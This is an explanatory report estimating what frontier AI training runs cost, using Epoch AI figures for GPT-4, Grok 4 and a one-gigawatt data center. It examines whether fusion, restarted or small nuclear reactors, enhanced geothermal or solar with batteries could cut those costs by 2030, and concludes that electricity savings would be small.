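# Whether energy breakthroughs or supply-chain changes could make frontier AI training cheaper within a few years

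## What a frontier training run costs and where the money goes

Training turns a large body of text, images and other data into a working AI model. Frontier models are among the most capable, and usually the most compute-intensive, at the time of their release. Training one uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Cheaper electricity, new chip factories, better chips or different trade rules could each lower that cost by about 2030. How much each could lower it depends first on how much of the total cost it affects.

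### Training, chips and data centers

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine which word it produces after a given stretch of text. The parameters start out random. In pre-training, usually the longest stage, the training program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards successful attempts.

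A training run consists of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest runs take more than 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2025, was the first model above that threshold in the records of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI extrapolates that there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

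Developers train frontier models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games that carry out thousands of multiplications at once. An ordinary processor works through only a few instructions at a time, which would be far too slow. The best-known GPU is Nvidia's H100, with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the number format most common in training. Google designs its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The chips sit in servers with memory and ordinary processors, and a fast network connects the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one model. A data center is the building that houses the servers and network, along with the equipment that supplies power and removes heat.

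People use "the cost of training" for at least three different sums. The first is the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. The second is the cost of R&D compute, which is all the computing used to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data (training text that other models write), unreleased models and the final runs. The largest developers spend billions of dollars a year on it. The third is the cost of building the data center, which is tens of billions of dollars, but the owner will use it for years, for many training runs and for inference (answering customers' requests). Someone who confuses these sums can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

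### The price of a single run

For the final run there is a simple formula. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use it in this form:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The part in parentheses is the computation one chip completes in an hour. Utilization is the share of its peak speed that the chip achieves in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Dividing the run's total computation by this hourly output gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the hourly price gives the cost in dollars.

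A training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips would cost about $160 million, assuming 35% utilization and a price of $2 per chip-hour. One chip does 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600, or about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP, in an hour, so the run needs about 80 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, it would take 33 days.

These inputs are very uncertain. For pre-training and fine-tuning, Denain and Wu use ranges of 15% to 35% for utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 for the hourly price. The same run costs $120 million at the favorable end of both ranges and about $560 million at the unfavorable end. Developers can also train with shorter, less precise numbers, which the chips process faster. At the 8-bit peak speed that Denain and Wu use, 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the $160 million run would cost $105 million if utilization did not fall.

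Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the cost per FLOP. The model has to write out each whole attempt, word by word, before the scoring program can reward it, and chips are much less efficient at generating text than at processing it in bulk. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix, which suggests how little anyone outside the companies knows about it. At 5%, each FLOP costs seven times as much as at 35%. Two runs with the same FLOP count can therefore have very different costs, depending on how much of the work was reinforcement learning.

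The price per chip-hour varies with the contract, and a rental rate covers the chip, its share of the server, network, building and electricity, and the provider's profit. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that its 2026 filing to sell shares describes such compute as costing "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The company expects to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The $2 in the example is a round figure from the middle of a range, and a developer that needs compute quickly in late 2026 may well pay more.

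### Estimates for real models

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough history of these costs. It covers 41 models from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. It estimates their costs in three ways, drawing on 142 historical hardware prices.

Their preferred method starts from what the hardware cost to buy. A cluster of chips is still there when the run ends, so charging the whole purchase to one model would be wrong; the fair charge is the value that the hardware lost in the meantime. This is the amortized cost. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which newer chips improve on price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys. They put that rate at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth 72% of its price after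 one year. For a single run they used a straight-line version:

amortized cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. Suppose a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $40,000 when training begins. It loses about $12,900 over a year of use, or $1.47 an hour, before electricity. When new chips improve faster, old ones lose value faster, so each hour of using an old chip costs its owner more.

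By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. The hardware for GPT-4 had cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortized figure. Across all the models, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The second method, which multiplies chip-hours by the rental prices of cloud companies, gave nearly the same growth but costs about twice as high on average. Two estimates for the same run can therefore differ by a factor of two simply because one assumes the chips were owned and the other that they were rented. The data are weakest for Google's models, because Google does not sell its TPUs and Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what the chips were worth. Without those models, the growth rate rises to about threefold a year.

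On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortized cost of the final run, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%.

The third method covers the whole development of a model, including experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary for Epoch AI, gives the split: 47–67% for hardware (the fuller paper has 64% as the upper figure), 29–49% for research staff, including their shares in the company, and 2–6% for energy. The staff figures are rough. The researchers counted the names on each technical report, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra, guessed what fraction of each person's time went into the model, and multiplied by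 typical pay, a median of about $330,000 a year. They think the 49% for Gemini Ultra is unusually high, partly because its report lists so many names and Google gets its own chips cheaply.

None of the three methods counts what developers pay for data. They also leave out the cost of the data center building and its cooling and power equipment, except to the extent that rental prices include it. The percentages describe models from 2020 to 2023, before developers used much of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

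Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a more recent model that xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. At 35% utilization, that many chip-hours would yield about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the worked example above. The electricity figure combines four factors: an H100 draws at most 700 watts; the other equipment around it roughly doubles that (a factor of 2.03); cooling and power conversion add a fifth; and the average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak.

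Epoch AI calculated the dollar figure in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives a median of $490 million. Adding the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity, at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), also gives $490 million. The match makes the hourly price more credible, but both calculations use the same estimate of 246 million chip-hours, which is based on xAI's often vague public statements about how much larger its runs had become. Any error in that estimate would change both results proportionally. At those electricity prices, the run's 310 GWh would cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5–13% of the total, a range that includes the 9% average for the older models.

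Dollar figures for 2026 are less specific. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. It shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, which would mean about $400 million in 2023 dollars. Under the trend that Cottier and colleagues measured, the cost would have risen from GPT-4's $40 million to more than $700 million by that month, and would reach about $1 billion at the start of 2027. The chart is better read as a minimum than as evidence of a slowdown, because the database has cost estimates for only some models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said in April 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

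### The yearly bill of a data center

The hourly rental rate for a training run has to cover the building, the network and the power connection, but it doesn't list them separately, so seeing those costs requires an estimate for the whole data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the main results of a May 2026 model by Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier. In the model, a typical American data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment would cost $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run.

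Those two sums can't be compared directly, because one is paid once and the other every year. They are usually combined into a total cost of ownership, which spreads purchases over their lifetimes and adds yearly running costs. Epoch AI spreads the purchases with a capital recovery factor, the formula used to set mortgage payments. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, the factor is r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n). At 8% over five years it is 0.25, so a company that borrows $100 million for servers must pay about $25 million a year to repay the loan with interest over their useful life. Epoch AI's factors are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility, which lasts much longer. At those rates, $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year, compared with $130 million for $1 billion of building. Land does not wear out, so its yearly cost in the model is just the return the money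 could have earned elsewhere.

The facility costs about $8.5 billion a year in total. Servers account for 60% of that, leaving about $3.4 billion for everything else.

| Item | Cost per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% |
| Networking, building, substations, outside cabling | $2.5 billion | 29% |
| Running costs, including electricity | $0.9 billion | 11% |

Most of the running costs are electricity, which can be calculated from the model's inputs. The computers draw an average of 71% of their one-gigawatt capacity, and cooling and power conversion add 14% to that, for an average draw of about 810 megawatts. That comes to 7.1 billion kWh a year, which costs roughly $590 million at 8.34 cents per kWh. Even free electricity would therefore cut the yearly bill by only 7%.

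The yearly cost depends most on the assumed useful life of the servers. It rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. That difference is several times the running cost, and nobody can yet know how long equipment this new will stay useful. Old chips keep working, but at some point a newer chip does the same job so much more cheaply that the space and power are worth more than the old chip's output.

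The model assumes a simplified facility whose servers are all Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. Using other servers would change both the largest item in the total cost and the building that houses them. Prices for power, land, labor and construction are mostly American averages, and Epoch AI had to estimate state tax breaks for data centers from incomplete public records. The model also assumes that the facility takes all its power from the grid. Some developers now build their own power plants on site, which would likely raise the cost of the facility and could raise or lower the price of electricity. The total covers computing capacity, whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, and excludes the cost of researchers.

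Training Grok 4 took 310 GWh, which the modeled data center would use in 16 days at about 19 GWh a day. The data center's yearly bill is $8.5 billion, so 16 days comes to about $370 million. The chips are of different generations and the comparison is crude, but the result is roughly similar to the $490 million that Epoch AI calculated from chip-hours.

### Experiments, failed runs and models nobody releases

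Because no developer knows in advance exactly which training run to do, each also pays for smaller-scale trials, synthetic data and whole models it decides not to release before the final run. Denain and Wu tried to measure these costs. For OpenAI, they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they had better data because both companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared each company's disclosed spending over a year with the cost of the models it released in a window one quarter later, since companies spend the money some months before a model appears. They estimated the cost of those models with the formula given earlier.

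| Company | R&D compute spending in the period | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

So the final runs took between a tenth and a quarter of the money, at companies that differ in size by a factor of more than twenty. The MiniMax number depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to about 12%, with an interval from 6% to 24%. Excluding them lowers the share somewhat too much, because it removes Hailuo from the final runs but leaves the research behind it in the total. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not its own hardware, so its true share is probably a little lower. The percentages are shares of spending, not computation. A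 research dollar buys fewer FLOP than a dollar in the final run, because experiments leave chips idle between jobs and while engineers hunt for bugs.

Denain and Wu treat the three companies as a small sample. They had expected followers to spend relatively more on final runs than leaders, since a follower can copy what already works and skip much of the searching. MiniMax's spending matched that expectation, but Z.ai's did not.

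Even so, the finding does not fit well with the older split between hardware, staff and energy. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. The shares at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai imply a multiple of about 4 to 10 in dollars. Part of the gap arises because the newer figure covers all of a company's research, not only the work behind one model. But if experiments now use much more computing than Cottier and colleagues assumed, hardware's share of the cost has risen since 2023 and the share spent on staff has fallen.

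Anthropic's figures suggest the same. The company spent $9.7 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures relayed by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Computing accounted for $6.8 billion, or 70%, leaving 30% for staff and everything else. The evidence is thin because Epoch AI drew on press reports of an "optimistic" company projection of a $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion in revenue, and the computing figure includes inference. Even so, it would be surprising if research staff still made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model.

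The final training run is an even smaller share of a large developer's total compute spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, and a run on the scale of Grok 4 would be about 1% of that. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Much of this spending goes to serving customers.

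A fall in the price of chips or power would lower the cost of experiments and final runs by a similar proportion, because both use the same kinds of chips and buildings. Counting experiments therefore raises the dollar savings but has little effect on the percentage saved. If xAI's habits resembled those of the three companies, the R&D compute behind a $490 million run would have cost between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion, and a 20% fall in the cost of computing would have saved xAI at least $430 million instead of about $100 million.

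### From shares to savings

Energy makes up 2%, 7% or 9% of the cost of a frontier training run, depending on which other costs are included.

| What the bill covers | Computing hardware | Energy | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run, models up to 2023 (Cottier and colleagues) | 90%, including networking | 9% | not counted |
| Whole development of four models (Cottier and colleagues) | 47–67%, including networking | 2–6% | staff, 29–49% |
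| One-gigawatt data center, per year (Epoch AI) | 60%, servers only | about 7% | networking, building and other costs, about 33% |

The data center model is the best basis for judging future savings. It is the most recent, and it includes the buildings and power connections that the older study left out. Given a share, the saving follows from one multiplication:

saving on the total = share of the cost × fall in that input's price

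If servers become 30% cheaper, the yearly bill falls by 0.60 × 0.30, or 18%. If electricity becomes 30% cheaper, the bill falls by 0.07 × 0.30, or about 2%. Halving the bill through servers alone would take an 83% cut in their price. Savings on separate inputs add up, and the same calculation applies to the parts of a server. If a component makes up a quarter of a server's price and becomes half as expensive, the server becomes 12.5% cheaper and the yearly bill falls by 7.5%. But this happens only if the component's buyer passes the saving on, and a chip company with more orders than it can fill has little reason to.

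When chips get faster, prices should be compared per FLOP. Suppose a new server costs 50% more than the old one but does twice the computation with the same power and floor space. The server is then 25% cheaper per FLOP, and electricity, networking and the building are each 50% cheaper per FLOP because they support twice the output. With servers at 60% of the cost and the other items at 40%, the total cost per FLOP falls by 35% (0.60 × 25% + 0.40 × 50%). More than half of that saving comes from the other items, even though their prices didn't change.

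The rule gives the saving on a run of fixed size. If a developer spends that saving on a larger run, its total bill will not fall.

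## What cheaper electricity could save, and when new sources could supply it

### The most that free electricity could save

Electricity accounts for about $0.59 billion of the $8.5 billion yearly bill in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center. Free electricity would save 7% of the bill, and halving its price would save 3.5%. Because the data center uses 7.1 billion kWh a year, each one-cent change in the price per kWh changes the bill by $71 million, or 0.83%.

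Epoch AI's price of 8.34 cents per kWh is an average of what industrial customers paid in each American state in 2024, weighted toward states with more data center projects. Those prices include delivery over the grid, but a power plant's selling price usually doesn't. A data center that pays 8.34 cents with delivery included therefore wouldn't save money by buying from a distant plant that charges 8 cents before delivery.

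Electricity made up 5–13% of the cost of training Grok 4. The range is wide mainly because the assumed price runs from 8 to 20 cents per kWh. Epoch AI thinks xAI ran its Colossus data center mostly on mobile gas turbines during the training, so grid prices are a poor guide to what the company paid. Even at the same electricity price, electricity's share would be lower for Grok 4 than for the modeled data center, because the run cost $1.58 in total for every kWh it used, compared with $1.20. At 8.34 cents per kWh, Grok 4's electricity would have cost $26 million, or 5.3% of the total. Epoch AI priced Grok 4 at about $2 per chip-hour, a rental rate for an older generation of chips that also covers the provider's profit, which raises the total and lowers electricity's share.

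The 7% also depends on how long the servers last and on other costs, though the $0.59 billion does not. Electricity makes up 4.5% of the yearly bill if the servers wear out in three years and 8.4% if they last seven. If every other cost fell by half while electricity stayed the same, electricity would rise to 13% of the smaller bill.

Servers are 60% of the bill, so a 12% fall in their price would save as much as free electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the hardware for a given amount of computation gets 28% cheaper each year. At that rate, falling hardware prices would save as much as free electricity in about four and a half months.

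### How long a new source takes to become cheap

After a new energy technology first works in an experiment, it takes years for a first plant to sell electricity and longer still, if things go well, for many plants to sell it cheaply. A data center's bill falls only at that last stage, and the two best-documented cases suggest that it takes decades to reach.

Enrico Fermi's team set off the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. An experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs in 1951, and the first full-scale American plant, at Shippingport, started up in 1957. Nuclear power reached about a fifth of American electricity only around 1990, and by then new reactors had become more expensive. The newest large American reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. They cost about $35 billion, or almost $16,000 per kilowatt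 of capacity, against an original estimate of $14 billion.

Solar power took just as long but became cheap. Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and large solar plants began to compete with coal and gas on price some sixty years later. According to *It's Getting Hot In Here*, a commentary by the investment firm Stonepeak, cutting solar costs by 90% took two decades and Chinese mass production. Over the longer run, the price of a panel has fallen by about a fifth each time the total number of panels ever made has doubled.

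At that rate, halving the price takes about three doublings. A panel maker can complete those in a few years because its product is small and identical every time, while a country that finishes two large, partly custom reactors in a decade completes hardly any. This is the main argument for small reactors and standardized geothermal plants. It is a good argument, but the savings would come only after the doublings.

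### Fusion

A fusion plant would join light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium (two heavy forms of hydrogen), and capture the energy they release. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot and stay dense for long enough to react. Physicists measure progress with the ratio Q, the energy that fusion produces divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. Only one machine has exceeded Q = 1, the National Ignition Facility, a government laser laboratory in California (Shankland, 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*). It first did so in December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, roughly 100 times the energy that fusion produced.

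Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a spinout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, may be next. It is building SPARC, a tokamak, or doughnut-shaped machine that holds the fuel in place with magnets. Shankland, who works for CFS, writes that SPARC's designers aimed for Q above 10, so it could fall well short of that and still exceed Q = 1. He also writes that the company has tested 13 of the main magnets, the part outside experts had doubted most, with consistent results. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that SPARC would be nearly complete by the end of the year. By the summer, according to Fusion Energy Base, chief executive Bob Mumgaard was saying that it was about 80% built and that construction would finish in early to mid 2027. CFS still expects net energy in 2027. That seems achievable, but it leaves only months to start up a new kind of machine.

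SPARC is an experiment and will not supply electricity. CFS wants to open its first power plant, the 400-megawatt ARC, in Virginia in the early 2030s. It describes ARC's design as preconceptual and is still arranging the zoning permit and grid connection. A spokesperson told ENR that construction could start in 2027 or 2028. CFS also needs a working "blanket", the layer around the plasma that absorbs neutrons, turns their energy into usable heat and shields the rest of the machine. Andrew Sowder of the Electric Power Research Institute told Utility Dive that blanket technology is immature everywhere, although he thinks it can work at scale.

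Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from ARC on the condition that SPARC first achieves net energy, according to Nuclear News' *Google announces power purchase agreement with Commonwealth Fusion* (2025). The electricity will go into the regional wholesale market, and Google will pay for and receive clean energy credits. Neither side has published a price. CFS puts the cost of the plant in the billions of dollars rather than the tens of billions, which is still a wide range. If the plant runs 90% of the time, repaying $1 billion over 30 years at 8% interest would add about 3 cents to the cost of each kWh, and repaying $10 billion would add 28 cents.

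Helion Energy, a company in Washington State backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, has promised to deliver power much earlier. Its design fires two clouds of plasma at each other and squeezes them with magnets, and Helion hopes to draw electricity straight from the magnetic field, without a steam turbine. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts from 2028, the earliest date any fusion company has offered a technology company. Washington State's health department granted the plant, called Orion, licenses for radioactive materials and air emissions, as Łysoń (2026) reported in *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*.

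But the schedule is slipping. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the company had removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year. Jackie Siebens, a Helion director, told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and another executive said it would reach full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. The contract requires Orion to be connected and operating by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether that means selling electricity. Helion once said its prototype, Polaris, would produce more electricity than it consumed as soon as 2024. The company now aims only to show that Polaris can turn some fusion energy into electricity.

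Two plasma physicists published doubts about the design in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably couldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's approach also requires the fuel's ions to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably wouldn't. Helion replies that it can recover electricity before the ions cool, and far more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Results from Polaris could settle much of this, but Helion publishes less than its competitors.

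By 2030, then, fusion might supply 50 megawatts, about 6% of the average draw of the one-gigawatt data center. Zero is more likely.

### New and restarted nuclear reactors

Fission reactors split uranium atoms and use the heat to make steam. The physics has been settled for eighty years, but it is still uncertain how quickly and cheaply the reactors can be built. Small modular reactors, which produce up to about 300 megawatts each, are meant to be faster and cheaper to build because most of their parts would be made in a factory and assembled on site. Advanced reactors are cooled with molten salt, liquid sodium or helium instead of water, which lets them run hotter or at lower pressure.

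Google made the first such commitment for data centers in October 2024, when it agreed to buy up to 500 megawatts by 2035 from reactors designed by Kairos Power, a California company. Under a 2025 plan, the first unit would deliver 50 megawatts in 2030 to the Tennessee grid, which serves Google's data centers there. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is working on a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming for 2030 or soon after. Amazon is aiming for 5 gigawatts by 2039 and has backed X-energy, which raised money on the stock market in April 2026 (Blum, 2026, *The earth beneath your feet just minted a $10 billion company*). First-of-a-kind reactors are seldom finished on time, but if the Kairos and TerraPower projects are, new designs will supply about 0.4 gigawatts in 2030.

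The most advanced American attempt so far to build a small reactor plant failed on price. NuScale and a group of utilities in Utah planned six units with a total of 462 megawatts. By early 2023 the estimated cost had risen to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt, and the projected price of its electricity had risen from 5.8 to 8.9 cents per kWh, even after federal subsidies. The partners canceled the project that November.

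Mass production could bring that down. Suppose the cost of small reactors fell by a fifth with each doubling of the total number built, as it did for solar panels. Getting from $20,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt would take a little over six doublings, or a more than 70-fold increase in the number built. At $5,000, with the same financing assumptions as for the fusion plant, construction would add 5.6 cents to each kWh, and fuel, staff and upkeep would add at least 3 cents more. Even after a three-quarters cut in construction costs, the electricity would therefore cost at least 8.6 cents per kWh, roughly the grid price in Epoch AI's model. The first units are due around 2030, so mass production can't lower reactor costs in time to affect training costs this decade.

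Restarting closed reactors is quicker. Constellation Energy shut down Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 2019 because it was losing money (the 1979 accident happened in Unit 2). In September 2024 it agreed to restart the 835-megawatt reactor and sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. It first aimed to restart in 2028, then in 2025 moved the date up to 2027. NextEra Energy plans to reopen the 615-megawatt Duane Arnold plant in Iowa for Google in early 2029. Holtec's 800-megawatt Palisades plant in Michigan has contracts with rural electric cooperatives rather than a data center. The three reactors total about 2.3 GW, and hardly any other closed American reactors are still intact.

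The Three Mile Island deal also shows why electricity from a cheap source can still be expensive. Constellation put the restart at $1.6 billion, or $1,900 per kilowatt, an eighth of the cost of Vogtle. Over 20 years at 8%, that adds about 2.5 cents per kWh to the 3 to 4 cents that American reactors typically spend on fuel, staff and upkeep. Yet analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated at the time that Microsoft would pay 11 to 11.5 cents. Constellation could charge that much because large amounts of round-the-clock power are scarce. Contracts with reactors already running, such as Amazon's with the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, redirect electricity that other customers would have used and add no supply.

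### Enhanced geothermal

Conventional geothermal plants depend on natural underground reservoirs of hot water, which few places have. Geothermal supplies only 0.4% of American electricity, according to Gallucci's *Fervo and Google sign world's largest deal for next-gen geothermal power*. Enhanced geothermal makes its own reservoir with techniques from the oil and gas industry. At Cape Station in Utah, Fervo Energy drills about 10,000 feet down to rock hotter than 400 degrees Fahrenheit (about 200°C), turns the drill sideways for another 7,500 feet and cracks the rock with high-pressure water. The rock stays hot day and night, and water circulates through the cracks, comes up hot enough to drive a turbine and goes back down to be reheated.

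Enhanced geothermal is the only one of the new technologies that already has a commercial plant. Researchers at Los Alamos in New Mexico began experimenting with it in the 1970s, and Fervo Energy opened a 3.5-megawatt pilot plant in Nevada in 2023. Fervo announced that the first 33-megawatt block at Cape Station entered commercial operation on September 30, 2026, one day before the contract required. The company expects two more blocks by January 2027 and another 400 megawatts in 2028. In *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone*, Patel (2026) presents the early results as new evidence that engineered reservoirs work, but identifies technical, economic and operational problems to solve before the method can scale. The whole investment depends on how quickly the rock cools, which two months of operation cannot show.

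Google has signed the largest contract. Fervo Energy's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing for investors, describes a 15-year sale of 396 megawatts to Google, delivered in four steps from the third quarter of 2028. Fervo must also offer Google about 600 megawatts more, with operation guaranteed by June 2030. The power is for a data center in Utah that Google hasn't found a site for yet. Fervo expects to be able to deliver directly to the site in the first half of 2030, if regulators agree. If Fervo meets every date, Cape Station will have somewhat more than 1 gigawatt by mid-2030, enough for one very large data center, but some of that power is already committed to Californian utilities.

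Analysts have pointed to nearer-term problems. Jefferies expects crowded transmission lines to force Fervo to hold back some output in 2027, according to Utility Dive. The investment bank William Blair cites grid connections, the need for capital and the risks of a first project.

Geothermal electricity currently costs more than grid power. David Ulrey, Fervo's finance chief, told S&P Global reporter Huq (2026) that contracts range from 10 to 13 cents per kWh. Those prices already benefit from a tax credit that runs through 2033. Stonepeak puts the present cost at 12.8 to 20.2 cents. Google and Fervo have not disclosed their price. According to Canary Media, Fervo claims in its stock market filing that its first phase, at $7,000 per kilowatt, can already compete with nuclear plants, which is clearly true of the Vogtle plant. The company expects the second phase to cost $5,500 per kilowatt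 and hopes to reach $3,000 eventually. Chief executive Tim Latimer thinks its power would then be the cheapest of any kind.

With the same financing assumptions as before, going from $7,000 to $3,000 would take about 4.5 cents off each kWh, lowering contracts from 10 to 13 cents to 5.5 to 8.5 cents. But it may take a long time. The drop from $7,000 to $5,500 comes as Cape Station grows from 100 to 500 megawatts, a fall of about 10% per doubling, half the rate of solar panels. At that pace, Fervo would reach $3,000 after building nearly 30 GW, seven times all the geothermal capacity ever developed in the United States. Two points are a weak basis for a trend, and the second is a forecast. Drilling, a large part of the cost, has improved much faster: Stonepeak reports a 70% fall in two years, and Fervo recently drilled a well of nearly 19,500 feet in 21 days. The timetable of a competitor,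 XGS Energy, seems about right. Its commercial chief, Lucy Darago, told Huq that XGS wants to bring costs down to about 5 cents and match natural gas between 2032 and 2035.

### Solar power with batteries

Solar panels already produce some of the cheapest electricity in the world, but only in daylight. To run a data center on them through the night, a developer has to build several times as much capacity as the data center uses, store the midday surplus in batteries and keep backup power for cloudy weeks. Stonepeak gives 2.4 to 3.6 cents per kWh for solar power used as it is generated and 5.4 to 8.2 cents for a round-the-clock supply. The firm invests in energy projects and is making a case for geothermal, so the second range is unlikely to understate solar's cost. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) expects solar to play an important role but notes that today's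 battery systems run down after a few hours.

Storing power for longer takes more batteries, and Abu Dhabi is now buying them on a very large scale. In January 2025 the state-owned company Masdar announced a plant with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries that would supply a steady 1 GW from 2027, for about $6 billion. Spread over 20 years at 8%, that is $610 million a year for 8.8 billion kWh, or 7 cents per kWh before upkeep. The site gets much more sun than most of the United States, and Masdar can buy Chinese equipment at world prices, so an American version would cost more. It would cost far more where winters are dark, because it would need enough panels to meet demand in the worst weeks.

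Solar is the only source here that can also be built in large amounts before 2030. American developers have recently added around 30 GW of large solar plants a year. Solar plants usually average about a quarter of their capacity, so each year's additions produce as much electricity as 7 or 8 GW running constantly, more than all the fusion, geothermal and nuclear projects above combined. Technology companies have bought solar power for years, mostly through contracts that match their yearly use rather than their use at night. In December 2024, Google and the developer Intersect Power announced a plan to put data centers next to new solar, wind and battery plants, with the first phase due in 2026. Federal tax credits for solar are now expiring, which will raise the price of new American projects for a while.

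### The best case for cheap power by 2030

Applied to the one-gigawatt data center, the prices above have the following effects:

| Source | Price per kWh | Change in the yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Geothermal, current contracts (Huq) | 10–13 cents | +1.4% to +3.9% |
| Restarted reactor, Microsoft's contract (Jefferies estimate) | 11–11.5 cents | +2.2% to +2.6% |
| Round-the-clock solar (Stonepeak) | 5.4–8.2 cents | −2.5% to −0.1% |
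| Geothermal, target for 2032–2035 (Huq) | 5 cents | −2.8% |
| Free electricity | 0 cents | −7% |

The new power that technology companies have contracted for would make training slightly more expensive, because they are paying extra for supply that is large, steady and, in most cases, carbon-free.

The strongest argument for optimism is solar power and batteries, whose prices have been falling for a long time and might keep falling. A 90% fall over two decades is 11% a year. If the cost of a complete system like Masdar's fell that fast for another four years, its electricity would go from 7 cents to 4.4 cents by late 2030. A data center that got all its power at that price would save 3.3% of its yearly costs, which is $16 million for a run that cost as much as Grok 4. This estimate is generous, because land, labor and wiring don't get cheaper the way panels do, and few American sites could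 match Abu Dhabi's starting price.

Developers that pay much more than the grid price could save more. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the top of Epoch AI's range for Grok 4, electricity would make up 15% of the data center's total bill, and switching to 8-cent power would cut that bill by 9%. Ordinary grid power would provide this saving without any new source of energy.

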